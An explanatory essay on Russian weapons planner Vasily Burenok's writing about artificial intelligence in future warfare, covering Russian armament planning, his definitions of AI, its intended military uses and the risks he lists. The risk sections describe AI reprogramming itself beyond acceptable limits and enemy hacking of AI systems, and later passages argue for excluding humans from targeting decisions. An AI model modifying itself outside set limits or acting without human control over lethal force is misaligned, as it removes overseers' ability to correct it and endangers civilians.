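# Vasily Burenok on artificial intelligence in future Russian military confrontation

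## Who Burenok is and how Russia plans its weapons

Vasily Mikhailovich Burenok is a Russian specialist in weapons planning, the work of deciding years in advance which arms a state should develop and buy. He is a reserve major general with a doctorate in technical sciences. He has led the 46th Central Research Institute of the Defence Ministry (the 46th Institute) and the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences (RARAN), which both advise the Russian state on such decisions. Since 2018 he has written about how artificial intelligence will change warfare. In *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, the American analyst Anya Fink (2021) found plenty of excited Russian media coverage of individual weapons but little serious analysis, and treated Burenok as an exception. His profession gives his articles some weight, because a weapons planner who argues that AI will be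 a fundamental technology of future war is also arguing about where research money should go now.

### Career and posts

Burenok was born in 1957 in the Chernihiv region of Ukraine. He graduated with honours from a military engineering school in Kaliningrad in 1979 and took a second degree in electronic engineering in Moscow by evening study. In 1997 he completed the higher courses at the General Staff's academy. According to the biography published by Armament and Economics, a Russian online journal where he is editor-in-chief, he has more than 400 publications and 96 inventor's certificates, the Soviet counterpart of patents, and directed the 46th Institute from 2002 to 2014. He became president of RARAN in 2011, so he ran both for about three years.

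Burenok left his post as head of the institute in 2014, though some Western texts still call him its current head. Fink describes the institute as Burenok's "intellectual home" and says he keeps a close relationship with it. Burenok also continues to write with its staff. Gennady Babkin, his co-author on two articles about planning, worked there in 2021.

It is less clear whether he still heads the academy in late 2026. Burenok and Ivkin (2024), in the anniversary history *Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences*, date his presidency from 2011 "to the present". The latest dated confirmation is from 24 February 2025, when the entry *BURENOK Vasily Mikhailovich* in War & Sanctions, a database kept by Ukrainian military intelligence, still listed him as president and as a member of the scientific and technical council of Russia's military-industrial commission. His 2026 article gives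 only his degree and academic title, but so did his 2024 article, when he certainly held the post, so the omission is not evidence that he has left. The journal's biography, which is the source for his editorship, is undated.

Burenok had worked ahead of official doctrine before he turned to AI. According to Fink, he led research around 2010 on "strategic deterrence through the use of force", the idea of using precision strikes to control how far a conflict escalates. The concept has since entered Russian doctrine.

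### The academy and the institute

RARAN now covers more than the rockets and artillery in its name. The Soviet Union had an Academy of Artillery Sciences from 1946 to 1953. President Boris Yeltsin refounded it by decree in April 1994, after weapons scientists and designers pressed for a body that would keep Russian arms from falling behind those of other industrial states. The decree assigned it research on precision missile, artillery and anti-aircraft weapons and on systems for controlling weapons and troops, and gave it a part in shaping basic research programmes. Burenok and Ivkin admit that in practice the academy long confined itself to rocket forces and artillery. In December 2013 the government approved a new charter that extended its work to all military-technical and defence-industrial policy.

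Today the academy has eleven scientific departments. Its members are scientists, weapons designers, military commanders and heads of defence plants. They do research, review draft laws, plans and programmes as independent experts, and prepare proposals for the State Armament Programme, Russia's long-term plan for developing and buying weapons. In 2016 the military-industrial commission made RARAN the lead scientific organisation for a council of chief designers of land weapons, and appointed Burenok to head the council. All this comes from an account that Burenok, the academy's president, wrote with Ivkin for its thirtieth anniversary. The account is good evidence of RARAN's formal duties, but Burenok and Ivkin name no decision that the academy changed, so it is weak evidence of the academy's influence.

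The 46th Institute belongs to the Defence Ministry itself. Like RARAN, it studies how Russia should develop and procure future weapons, but its staff also write the procedures the ministry uses to draw up the armament programme.

### Why technology comes first

The State Armament Programme covers ten years, and the president approves a new one every five. TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025) describes it as a plan for developing, producing and maintaining weapons and vehicles, which must address both existing threats and those that may arise later. Planners use a method called programme-target planning, in which they start with the tasks the armed forces must be able to perform, work out which weapons and technologies those tasks require, and fit the result to the money available.

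Ten years is a short time for this purpose, and Burenok explained why in a 2010 article in Armament and Economics, *Технические и технологические основы развития вооружения и военной техники* ("Technical and technological foundations of the development of weapons and military equipment"). He addressed an old dispute over whether weapons determine the character of war or the character of war determines which weapons armies develop. He argued that both depend on what he called basic technologies, such as smelting metal or making gunpowder. Soldiers can ask for improvements only within a basic technology that already exists. Once metal swords exist, a warrior can demand a longer or stronger one, but nobody could have asked a Stone Age armourer for a light, sharp and durable sword. In the nineteenth century armies demanded more accurate guns and got rifled barrels, but nobody thought to demand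 a shell that would steer itself to the target.

If that is right, a planner cannot wait for the armed forces to say what they need. He has to pick promising lines of research before anyone can describe the weapons they may lead to. Burenok thought it fairly easy to predict weapons based on known scientific principles, but extremely hard to predict those based on principles still unknown. He added that the state must fund this research because private investors will not pay for work with distant and uncertain returns.

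The article also shows how uncertain the choice is. Burenok listed six promising areas for the next generation of military technology, all of them applications of nanotechnology: structural materials, reduced visibility, soldiers' equipment, fuels and explosives, electronics, and protection against chemical and other hazards. He did not list AI, but eight years later he was writing about it as the future of weaponry.

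### From a list of threats to a budget

In *Scientific and Methodological Support for Substantiation of the Directions of Development*, Reulov, Demshin and colleagues (2022) describe how the ministry now makes this choice. Their revised procedure for selecting basic military technologies for the period to 2033 is a set of nine linked methods, which the defence minister approved in December 2021. Their main complaints about the previous procedure were that it tied research only loosely to the weapons the armament programme was meant to deliver, and that it needed so many highly qualified experts that assessing a technology took a long time.

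Planners first list the military-technical dangers facing Russia and score each for likelihood, severity and how much Russia needs to counter it. The current list extends to 2053. Two other lists, both extending to 2033, cover basic and critical military technologies and priority areas for fundamental and exploratory research.

Planners then sort the technologies drawn from these lists into three classes by purpose. The first includes technologies that improve existing weapons or support the next models of familiar types. The second includes those that counter a listed threat, and the third includes those that could produce a new kind of weapon and give Russia superiority over a likely opponent. AI could fit into any of the three. Software that finds targets faster for existing artillery would count as an improvement, a defence against drone swarms as a countermeasure, and a fully autonomous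 fighting machine as a new kind of weapon. Reulov and colleagues describe the method but not the contents of the lists, so their article does not show where the ministry placed AI.

The next step is the cost. An earlier method set the technology budget as a share of all the research and development money in the armament programme. Reulov and colleagues add up the individual costs instead. If the list for the coming period holds N technologies, and C₁ is the cost of the first, C₂ of the second and so on, the sum required is

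C = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N

A separate forecast of science and technology to 2038 limits what planners may treat as achievable.

Since the state may not be able to fund the whole programme, planners prepare versions for three funding levels. At the highest level, Russia counters all the listed threats and funds broad research, including work on unconventional weapons. At the middle level, it counters the most dangerous threats and supports most of the planned weapons. At the lowest level, which planners call critical, it counters only dangerous threats that are also highly probable, and research serves mainly to modernise existing arms. An immature technology is therefore much more likely to keep its funding when the budget is large.

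Four researchers at the 46th Institute wrote this study. Burenok was not one of them, but he presented their article to RARAN's journal as a member of the academy. His influence on the method shows in their explanation of what such a procedure is for, which cites a 2009 book on planning military technology of which he was the first author.

### Where the planning fails

The ten-year programme reaches the factories through the state defence order, a yearly set of contracts based on that year's part of the programme. Each year officials compare the weapons the forces have with those the programme called for, and use the next order to close the gap.

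Burenok, Babkin and Lavrinov (2021), in *The Mechanism of Technical Equipment of the Armed Forces*, thought this was the wrong way round. Work on a programme begins three or more years before it takes effect, and planners calculate the best path for one set of conditions. Once the conditions change, that path is no longer the best one, and trying to return to it wastes money. To show the scale of the problem, they cited the defence industry's debts. The state repaid about 800 billion roubles of defence companies' loans in 2016 and another 200 billion at the end of 2017, then restructured 750 billion in 2019, half of which it wrote off. They considered it obvious that mistaken goals caused a good part of this debt, but they gave no breakdown, and badly run companies would also have produced debts.

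They called for adaptability, meaning that planners should react quickly to new military tasks and unexpected scientific advances, and should base corrections to the plan on how rearmament is actually going. The yearly order already provides some of this, because officials draw it up closer to the time it covers and use current prices.

By 2026 Burenok had concluded that some of what the army uses does not fit into the State Armament Programme. Burenok, Lavrinov and Babkin (2026) wrote in *The New Look of the Weapon System* that the centralised system had been too slow to supply troops in the current fighting, and that volunteers, charities and private firms had filled the gap with commercial products. The programme binds suppliers to a task for years ahead at a fixed price, which these firms will not accept because they make whatever sells at the moment. Burenok and his co-authors proposed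 a second, looser programme for commercial goods, in which the Defence Ministry would state its needs and budget, and each contract would set quantities and delivery dates. AI software would often raise the same difficulty, since much of it comes from commercial developers.

Russia's central plans now include AI. Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024) reported that a new ten-year defence plan contained a section on it. In December 2025 the Kremlin said, according to TASS, that the armament programme for 2027–2036 would make wide use of AI and that the programme's parameters were ready for approval. The priorities it named included nuclear forces, air defence, communications, and uncrewed and robotic systems. The programme's dates have changed since 2021, when planners were preparing one for 2024–2033.

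### Looking towards 2050

No armament concept for the period to 2050 is readily found under Burenok's name. The closest is a separate essay for the Russian International Affairs Council by Roman Durnev and Kirill Kryukov, two of his subordinates at the academy, who ran its scientific and organisational department and wrote the 2018 article on AI with him. In it they forecast technologies for 2030, 2050 and 2070. They expected computer models of the brain to do most of the intellectual work of pattern recognition by 2050 and of rational thought by 2070. They also foresaw the mass use of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

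They acknowledged that each detail added to such a forecast makes it less likely to come true, because the probabilities multiply. Their dates for AI, at least, already look far too cautious. The essay is also their own work, and is a technology forecast, not a plan for arming the Russian forces.

### His main texts on AI

Burenok published five of his six main texts on AI in RARAN's journals, including four in the one he edits. He published the sixth, an April 2021 article, elsewhere.

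- 2018, with Durnev and Kryukov: *Intelligent weapons: the future of artificial intelligence in military affairs*, in Armament and Economics, a journal for specialists in defence economics, procurement and weapons planning.
- April 2021: *Artificial intelligence in the military confrontation of the future*, in Military Thought, the flagship journal of the General Staff, which addresses officers and military theorists. Fink's review summarises it in English.
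- Late 2021: *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, in RARAN's *Izvestiya* (Proceedings), for weapons scientists and designers. It grew out of a talk at the Army-2021 forum and concerns international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.
- 2024: *On the Prospects for the Weapons, Military and Special Equipment Development*, in Armament and Economics, on the lessons of the war in Ukraine.
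- 2025: *Battlefield Robotization*, in the same journal, on replacing crewed weapons with robotic systems.
- 2026, with Lavrinov and Babkin: *The New Look of the Weapon System*, again in Armament and Economics, on drones, AI and commercial products in the army's arsenal.

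## Burenok's case that AI will change warfare

Burenok's central claim is that AI is becoming a fundamental technology that will change armed combat and the economic, information and cyber struggles between states. He set it out most fully in Military Thought in April 2021. AI would be a "basic technology" in the terms of his 2010 article, meaning one the state has to fund before commanders can say exactly what they want from it.

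### The 2018 article on intelligent weapons

Burenok first used the term intelligent weapons (*razumnoe vooruzhenie*) for AI-enabled arms in a 2018 article with Durnev and Kryukov. It was the first article in an issue of Armament and Economics, whose contents page translates the title as "Reasonable Arms". Fink cites the article without describing it, and no summary is readily found, so its definition of intelligent weapons, any scale of autonomy and its forecasts remain unclear.

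*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) reports that Burenok defined AI systems in 2018 by intuition, adaptability and self-learning. It draws on a text from that year in the Russian defence magazine Arsenal Otechestva. Burenok's 2021 definition includes adaptability and self-learning but not intuition.

In a separate essay on future war, Durnev and Kryukov make more ambitious claims than Burenok did in 2021. They describe technology as moving from mechanization to automation to intellectualization, and compare this to evolution from an amoeba's reflexes to human self-awareness. They write that the process could end in systems that make rational decisions in an unlimited number of situations no algorithm covers. They imagine several leaps along the way, including the transfer of human consciousness to a non-biological medium. The comparison with evolution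 illustrates their forecast but gives little reason to believe it, since weapons do not have to develop as animals did.

Durnev and Kryukov usefully criticize military forecasters, who tend to assume that armies will keep the same kinds of weapons, only with faster fire and longer range. They expected weapons that work on different principles to replace them. In their forecast, states fight in cyberspace at the strategic level and use long-range precision weapons against each other's economies at the operational level. At the tactical level, soldiers with enhanced physical and mental abilities fight alongside autonomous weapons.

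### Automation and intellectualization

The April 2021 article is more sober. This account of it relies on Fink's review, which translates long passages, rather than on the Russian original.

Burenok began by complaining about a "fashionable tendency" among Russian journalists and military writers to call almost anything with a simple program in it AI. He thought this was harmful because real AI is immeasurably harder to create than even the most complex control system, and people who do not see the difference may stop trying to create it. The confusion could also mislead planners, because a ministry that counts better control software as AI can report progress without funding the harder research.

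Burenok was right that the vocabulary was a problem. Oleg Shakirov's survey of Russian writing for the European Leadership Network, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), found that the lack of common terminology complicated debate on AI within and between countries. It recommended that states compile a shared glossary.

Burenok distinguished automation from intellectualization. Automation means carrying out prewritten rules. Puranen and Kukkola describe Russia's most developed automated command systems as expert systems, which apply predefined rules and do not learn. Intellectualization means enabling a computer to make decisions under significant uncertainty, using incomplete information of different kinds, while the situation keeps changing. Burenok also required self-learning and adaptability. The system should be able to improve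 its own software and even program itself in situations its algorithms do not cover.

This definition leaves a gap between automation and AI. Engineers commonly train an image-recognition program on thousands of pictures of vehicles and then load it onto a drone. Nobody wrote the program's rules by hand, so it is more than automation in Burenok's sense, but it does not keep improving itself once it is on the drone. He also set no threshold for "significant" uncertainty, so it is hard to say when a control system becomes an AI system.

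### Why command is harder to automate than a weapon

Burenok argued that algorithms are easier to write for a weapon than for the command and control of forces, because a weapon's task is much more limited.

A simplified air-defence battery illustrates the easier case. Suppose its software launches a missile when an aircraft is within 20 kilometres, is approaching, and does not send the coded reply that friendly aircraft send. The battery's sensors can check each condition, and the same combination will come up many times. The software could still make a terrible mistake, such as shooting down an airliner, but designers can write the rule, test it and correct it.

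Now suppose a commander has one reserve battalion and expects an attack on either a northern position or a southern town. The reserve can save whichever place it goes to. A drone crew reports vehicles moving north, while an intercepted radio message points south but may be a deception. The commander rates the loss of the northern position at 50 and the loss of the town at 100. If p is the probability that the attack comes in the north, the expected losses are:

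- reserve sent north: 100 × (1 − p)
- reserve sent south: 50 × p

Sending the reserve north is better only if p, the probability that the attack comes in the north, is greater than two-thirds. At p = 0.6, the commander should send it south, for an expected loss of 30 instead of 40, even though the attack is more likely to come in the north. If another report raises p to 0.8, the reserve should go north, for an expected loss of 20 instead of 40.

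A computer can do this sum instantly. Estimating p from two conflicting reports, or deciding that the town matters twice as much as the position, is much harder. The next battle will also involve different ground, different units and perhaps a better deception. This is what Burenok meant when he wrote that in combat "similar situations do not repeat themselves". He concluded that nobody could write algorithms for every situation a commander might face, and that automation had so far only prepared information for the commander's decision.

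Burenok slightly overstated how much battles differ, since they resemble each other enough for armies to teach tactics and hold exercises. A system that learns needs patterns but does not need battles to repeat exactly. His argument is therefore strong against rules written in advance and much weaker against AI, which is why he thought command needed intellectualization.

Russia's later experience fits the order he predicted. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Russian AI for recognising targets and guiding uncrewed weapons was ahead of AI for analysing text, which higher-level command depends on. The study adds that weapon developers have plenty of data and can test their products in combat, while immature designs, a shortage of certified programs and organisational obstacles hold back command software. The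 gap may therefore reflect where Russia put its effort as much as the nature of command.

### Where Burenok expected AI to help

Burenok named nine areas in which armed forces could use AI. Three concern understanding a situation and deciding what to do: combining intelligence from many sources into one picture of the combat zone, forecasting political events and the enemy's actions, and producing orders as conditions change. Another three concern the confrontation itself: robotic systems with various levels of autonomy, attack and defence in computer networks, and propaganda, including the use of bots.

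The other three areas concern keeping an army supplied and equipped. AI would plan maintenance and the delivery of spare parts, monitor equipment and infrastructure to prevent accidents, and search technical documents for signs of what future weapons could look like.

Burenok does that last task professionally, and his interest in it shows elsewhere in the article. He picked out three trends in military AI worldwide. One was software that assesses a situation and helps to plan and control combat in real time, and the other two were tools for weapons planners. The first tool simulates many interacting units to estimate a weapon's effectiveness. The second reads unstructured scientific material and assesses how a discovery could change materials, components or manufacturing. Such software could reduce the number of experts the ministry needs to assess new technologies.

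Burenok's priorities for the technology were closer to the battlefield:

- **Data fusion.** AI would combine sound, images and electronic signals to classify threats and identify targets.
- **Group control.** AI would direct several robotic systems as one unit, sometimes together with crewed vehicles. Burenok wrote that foreign developers were working intensively on swarms for use in the air, on the sea and under water, and also on groups of very small satellites that would be harder for an enemy to disable.
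- **Target allocation.** AI would match weapons to targets using intelligence about the enemy and an assessment of one's own forces, and would revise the plan as the situation changed.

Together these would speed up the reconnaissance-strike cycle, the sequence of finding a target, choosing a weapon, striking and checking the result. A computer helps with target allocation, for example, because ten weapons can be assigned to ten targets, one to each, in 3,628,800 ways. Ordinary optimisation software can already find the best assignment if someone supplies the value of each target and the chance that each weapon will hit it. By Burenok's definition, AI is needed only to estimate those numbers from incomplete intelligence and update them during the battle.

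Burenok had higher hopes for AI combined with quantum computers, which can solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers. He thought the combination could design new weapons and materials and develop new strategies for war. He also expected a working quantum computer to break an opponent's military encryption almost instantly. Quantum code-breaking does not depend on AI, and Burenok exaggerated its reach, because known quantum methods mainly threaten public-key encryption and not every cipher an army uses.

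### Five unsolved problems

Burenok thought that developers in Russia and elsewhere still had to solve five problems:

- collecting and structuring knowledge about the political and military situation, so that a system can identify threats and suggest how to counter or reduce them
- modelling how people reason from mixed information in combat, and turning those models into programs
- enabling specialists to talk to a system in ordinary language, including when they give informal orders in situations that threaten their lives
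- planning and controlling combat with information that arrives continuously from reconnaissance, maps, weather reports and other sources
- training systems while they work, so that they accumulate skills.

The second problem shows that Burenok expected progress to come from researchers formalising human reasoning and writing it into computers, much as engineers built the older expert systems. Most progress since 2021 has instead come from large neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, images and other data. These networks have made conversation in ordinary language practical without anyone writing down a complete scheme of human thought.

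All five problems are also scientific. Burenok did not include shortages of money, computing chips or programmers, although these could stop a state from using solutions others had already found.

### The race with the United States

Burenok wrote of a "new technological race" and named the United States and China as countries making a major effort in AI. Fink points out that Burenok then described only American programmes.

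Burenok identified the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as the body that brought American military AI projects together. Not long after he wrote, in 2022, the Pentagon merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. He wrote that American developers were working on military systems that learn for themselves and on ways to counter an opponent's autonomous weapons. He also said they wanted AI for cyber operations and propaganda, and for gathering information to discredit other countries' governments, party leaders and political movements.

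Later in 2021, in the article on humanitarian law, Burenok gave figures for the scale of the American effort. He wrote that US spending on robotic systems with autonomous functions had grown more than sixfold in a decade, and that a third of American operational combat aviation was already uncrewed. He put worldwide investment in AI in 2018 at $27 billion, 55% of it American, and US companies' spending on AI development in 2020 at about $100 billion. The American share in 2018 comes to about $15 billion, so spending would have had to grow nearly sevenfold in two years to reach the 2020 figure. The two figures probably count different things, and Burenok gave no source for either.

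Puranen and Kukkola found that military writers in both Russia and China measure their countries against the United States and fear falling behind it, which likely explains Burenok's attention to it. But he left out China, a competitor with larger ambitions than Russia's. The Chinese government's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Some Chinese writers believe that an early lead could let China challenge American dominance even if only a small part of its forces used AI. They also expect people and AI to command together, whereas Russian writers usually give AI a supporting role.

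Burenok did not compare American programmes with Russian ones either. Fink considers a direct military comparison very difficult because the countries concentrate on different capabilities, but notes that Russia's civilian AI sector is smaller than the American and Chinese ones and lags behind them. The US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM, 2025) is harsher. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin called for automated military management systems to use protected Russian software and AI. T2COM says Russia has fallen short of this goal because of sanctions, capital flight and the departure of many IT professionals, and has relied heavily on China for AI-enabled weapons. T2COM belongs to a rival army, but it identifies practical obstacles that are not among Burenok's five problems.

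### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Burenok expected each AI system to handle a narrow range of tasks, as automated systems did in 2021. Unlike automated systems, AI systems would be able to learn and adapt within their tasks. He did not think armed forces should try to build a machine that could do everything a person can, arguing that a broader system would take too much work to create and would be less efficient in use. In his late 2021 article he added that "strong" AI, which would come close to human reason and improve itself, did not yet exist.

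General-purpose language models have weakened the argument about cost. A company trains one model at great expense, and its customers can then use it to translate documents, summarise reports, write software or draft plans, with little extra development for each task. The models of 2025 and 2026 can also write, run and correct their own programs, which is close to the self-programming in Burenok's definition. Adapting one general model may now cost a defence ministry less than building a dozen narrow systems, especially if anyone can download the model. Security Careers Help's *Russian Command and Control Transitioning Toward AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russia is adapting such models, including Llama and Mistral, for secure military networks. The website seems to be summarising the CSIS study, so its report is not independent confirmation.

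His argument about efficiency has held up better. A small drone has limited power and computing capacity, so it can run a program that only recognises vehicles but usually not a large language model. Target recognition and guidance, the uses that CSIS found to be most advanced in Russia, are narrow in this way.

In command, however, Burenok's preference for narrow systems conflicts with his own account of the work. A staff officer has to read many kinds of reports, understand informal orders and respond to unplanned situations. If such situations do not repeat, a system that handles only a narrow range of tasks is poorly suited to them.

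## The dangers of military AI and the role of the human

Burenok recommended military AI in his April 2021 article in Military Thought, but ended with a warning about it. In Fink's translation, he asked for "responsibility in creation". He wrote that if designers let any system, even the most perfect, plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms, they and all of humanity take "a very risky path" whose consequences nobody fully understands yet.

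Burenok thought AI's ability to reprogram itself was dangerous, but that ability was part of what distinguished AI from automation in his definition. This is awkward for his argument that Russia should develop AI. A state might still develop it if it feared that its rivals would do so first, and Burenok did write of a race. The state would then need some way to limit the danger, and later in 2021 he described how much of what this required was missing.

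### The eight problems

He did this in RARAN's *Izvestiya*, in his article on international humanitarian law. Burenok first listed what the law forbids, including attacks on civilians, attacks that make no distinction between military and civilian objects, and attacks that do civilians excessive harm for the military advantage gained. His plainest examples of protected objects were water, heating and gas pipelines, power grids and medical facilities. He then described eight problems, some of which he gave nicknames:

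1. Legality. A military AI system has to contain all the limits that humanitarian law sets, and keep to them in use.
2. The "judge" problem. The Nuremberg court could try the people who had committed or ordered war crimes. If an AI system decides to use force unlawfully, it is unclear whether the developer, the commander or someone else should answer for it.
3. The "bad parent". Rogue states or terrorist organisations may employ developers who deliberately ignore humanitarian law.
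4. Hacking. An enemy could insert malicious software that distorts what the system does. Some specialists expected strong AI to repel such attacks by itself, but Burenok saw no convincing evidence for this, since strong AI did not exist.
5. "Mental stability". An AI close to human reason might go mad, as people do, under jamming, electromagnetic radiation or the impact of blasts, bullets and fragments.
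6. "Bad upbringing". Strong AI could improve itself, and nobody knew how to keep the improvement within acceptable limits.
7. Humane conduct. The system would have to spare medical staff, the wounded, the shipwrecked and soldiers who surrender, and tell combatants from non-combatants in the same place.
8. Loss of motivation. Soldiers may stop improving their skills if AI does most of their work. Burenok extended this to humanity as a whole, which might lose its reason to develop once machines made better goods and works of art.

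Mental stability and limits on self-improvement, as Burenok described them, are problems of strong AI. There is little reason to expect a damaged computer to break down as an exhausted soldier does. Jamming and blast damage can corrupt the data a system relies on, but engineers can test for that. Legality, responsibility, hacking and humane conduct are more urgent because they arise with any weapon that selects its own targets, even a fairly simple one.

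Humane conduct is difficult for military AI because even a low error rate can put many civilians among its targets. Suppose a program correctly labels 95% of soldiers and 95% of civilians, and it looks at a village with 20 soldiers and 180 civilians. On average, it will label 19 soldiers and 9 civilians as soldiers, so about a third of the people it marks as targets will be civilians. Recognizing surrender is even harder, because soldiers signal it in many ways and sometimes fake it.

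Burenok reported that some specialists would hold the commander responsible. He doubted this was right, because a commander cannot control an AI system, especially a strong one. But a court can judge a commander for choosing to use a weapon whose behaviour he could not predict. Burenok's doubt is still reasonable if the weapon had passed thorough tests and then failed in a way nobody foresaw, because a court would have much more trouble judging the commander in that case.

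Burenok wanted an interstate agreement to stop and prosecute developers who ignore the law. He also took up other specialists' proposal for an international agreement and national rules on how states develop, test and adopt military AI. These would oblige developers to build in technical safeguards. He did not explain how one state would check another's software, which is easy to hide and to alter after an inspection.

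Burenok assumed that the irresponsible developers would come from outside the developed countries, which he said had a fairly respectful attitude to humanitarian law. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Russia's former defence minister, its chief of the General Staff and two other commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, a kind of object that Burenok listed as protected.

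### His evidence on drones, Google and the Pentagon

Burenok cited American drone strikes as evidence that existing robotic systems do not comply with the law, but his figures are unreliable. They come from a 2013 statement by Pakistan's Defence Ministry that 317 strikes since 2008 had killed at least 67 civilians. The Associated Press, in *Pakistan*, reported that the ministry also counted 2,160 dead militants. The ministry later retracted the statement. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Leaked official document records 330 drone strikes in Pakistan* (2014), unnamed senior defence officials called the figures "wrong and fabricated". Earlier in 2013, the Foreign Ministry had told a UN expert that drones had killed at least 400 civilians.

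His other figure, which he attributed to the legal charity Reprieve, was an average of 28 civilians killed for every terrorist in Yemen and Pakistan. Reprieve's *You Never Die Twice* (2014) examined 41 men whom the United States had reportedly targeted or killed more than once, and found that the attempts may have killed as many as 1,147 people, or 28 for each man. This figure counts all deaths per targeted man, and some of the dead may have been militants. Men who survived several strikes are also an unusual sample, because each failed strike adds to the deaths. Burenok's two sources contradict each other, since by the Pakistani ministry's count drones killed 32 militants for every civilian.

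Neither figure concerns AI, because people operated these drones and chose the targets from a list that the US president personally approved. But the strikes help explain why a machine would struggle to tell combatants from civilians. The leaked record that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published came from Pakistani officials in the districts concerned. After 2008 they mostly stopped counting civilians and sorted the dead into "local" and "non-local". A former official explained that it was very difficult to report whether a man had really been a militant. When a strike killed Mamana Bibi, a 67-year-old grandmother, in a field in 2012, the officials recorded one death and did not mention that she was a civilian. Anyone who trained or tested a targeting program on such records would build the same errors into it.

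Burenok gave Google as an example of a responsible developer. He wrote that staff protests had made it leave two projects for autonomous combat systems, Maven and JEDI, and that it had adopted a rule against developing weapons technology. He overstated the projects' purpose, since Maven used AI to analyse drone footage and JEDI was a general cloud-computing contract. In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI principles. If a company can drop such a pledge whenever it likes, Burenok's case for binding rules is stronger.

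Burenok dismissed the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a declaration of good intentions without any mechanism for carrying them out. He listed four: responsibility, avoidance of bias, systems whose workings staff can understand, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. He left out the fifth principle the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, reliability, which requires each system to have well-defined uses and to be tested for safety and effectiveness within them. His source was the Russian news site Gazeta.ru, which may explain the omission. The omission matters because testing is the closest the principles come to a mechanism. Since 2012 a separate Pentagon directive had required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces developed or fielded them. His criticism is therefore fair to the principles as he listed them but not to American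 policy as a whole. The agreement he proposed also lacked a mechanism.

### Taking people out of the strike cycle

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Burenok began to write about people mainly as a source of delay. In 2024 he argued that when one unit finds a target, every unit should know at once. He wanted the rest of the reconnaissance-strike cycle to be just as fast, and the armed forces to exclude people from it as far as possible. He reasoned that human involvement sharply slows assigning targets to weapons, which is fatal against a highly mobile enemy.

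Speed matters because a vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes but only 110 metres in ten seconds. How much an army gains by removing people depends on which step is slow. If passing on the coordinates and aiming the gun take nine minutes and the commander's approval takes 20 seconds, removing the commander saves little time. Burenok did not say how long each step takes.

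Burenok's evidence was the software that Ukraine uses. By his account, a program from the American company Palantir combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and recommends the order in which to strike targets. Another American company, Primer, supplies AI that analyses large amounts of information to help commanders understand the situation. Delta, a Ukrainian system, gathers reconnaissance and social media reports and helps units coordinate. All three systems he described help people decide faster. *AI soldier*, an article published by the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner after four years of war, describes the same division of labour, in which software gathers and analyses the data and humans make the final decisions. Burenok's examples are good evidence for using AI to advise commanders, but not for replacing them.

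The same article contains a strong argument for keeping people involved. Burenok wrote that radar screens were so full of drones, aircraft, missiles, bombs and even birds that air defence crews had great difficulty telling which side an object belonged to. Crewed aircraft carry secret equipment that identifies them as friendly, but he thought that losing a drone to friendly fire might do less harm than letting the enemy capture that equipment. He added that soldiers on the ground have the same identification problem, especially in cities. Militaries would have to solve this problem before removing people from the strike cycle, because a machine that cannot recognise its own side's infantry is unlikely to recognise a civilian.

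In the same issue of the journal, Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) set a firmer limit. They argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI cannot replace human intelligence, which includes moral judgement and a sense of duty. They wanted to use AI for work that is dangerous, or that wastes people's energy and does not need their creativity. They also reasoned that AI cannot surpass human intelligence because it derives from it, but this argument is weak, since people have long built machines that outperform them. Their moral argument is better, because a soldier can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial for obeying one. Buravlev and Vetoshkin could accept robots in dangerous places, as Burenok did, and still object to a machine that decides whom to kill.

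### Robots in place of crews

By 2025 Burenok had concluded that planners had been completely wrong about the role of crewed weapons on the battlefield. He wrote that tanks now fired from cover as armoured artillery, crewed aircraft had almost stopped appearing over the fighting, and ordinary vehicles could bring supplies no closer than 20 to 40 kilometres from the front. Soldiers had to carry the wounded by hand for so long that an unacceptable number died. He proposed robotizing all types of land weapons. This argument is humanitarian as well as military, at least for the side that owns the robots, because it would lose machines instead of crews.

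He also repeated his argument that the reconnaissance-strike cycle had shrunk to minutes or even seconds and that the human now played a negative role by slowing it down. Yet he expected the first machines to have human operators. He predicted assault units of remotely controlled robots, including robot dogs armed with a rifle, a grenade launcher or a machine gun, and he wanted remotely controlled armoured vehicles to take over the tasks of tanks. AI would analyse the situation and prepare decisions as far as possible. He saw greater autonomy, with less for the operator to do, as a research priority.

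Remote control keeps the crew out of danger, but a person is still in the cycle, so it does little to speed the cycle up. It also depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. An army that adopts Burenok's remotely controlled robots will therefore have a practical reason to make them more autonomous, even if it did not originally plan to.

### Group control

Robots of different types would have to work together, so Burenok proposed a system for group control. A group can spread over a wider area than a single robot, carry more kinds of equipment, and give a destroyed robot's task to another.

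Military specialists would write a library of scenarios, each a set of combat episodes for carrying out a mission. They would turn each scenario into a formal model, simulate it, test it with real robots at test ranges and in exercises, and then continue to work on it in actual missions. When the control system received an order, it would compare the task with the stored scenarios and pick the closest match. It would then simulate the fight repeatedly using the details of the mission, estimate how well each version worked, and choose the best plan.

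Suppose the task is to clear a trench and the closest scenario offers two routes. In the simulation, the road succeeds 80% of the time if it is clear and 20% if it is mined, while a path through the woods succeeds 60% of the time either way. If q is the probability that the road is mined, the chance of success by road is

0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.8 − 0.6q

The road is better only if q is less than one-third. As with the commander's reserve battalion, this probability has to come from reconnaissance. If the people who wrote the scenario never thought of mines, the system will treat q as zero and send the robots down the road.

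Burenok acknowledged that nobody had yet used group control for real combat missions in unpredictable surroundings. He recommended scenarios only as one of the most acceptable methods for an early stage.

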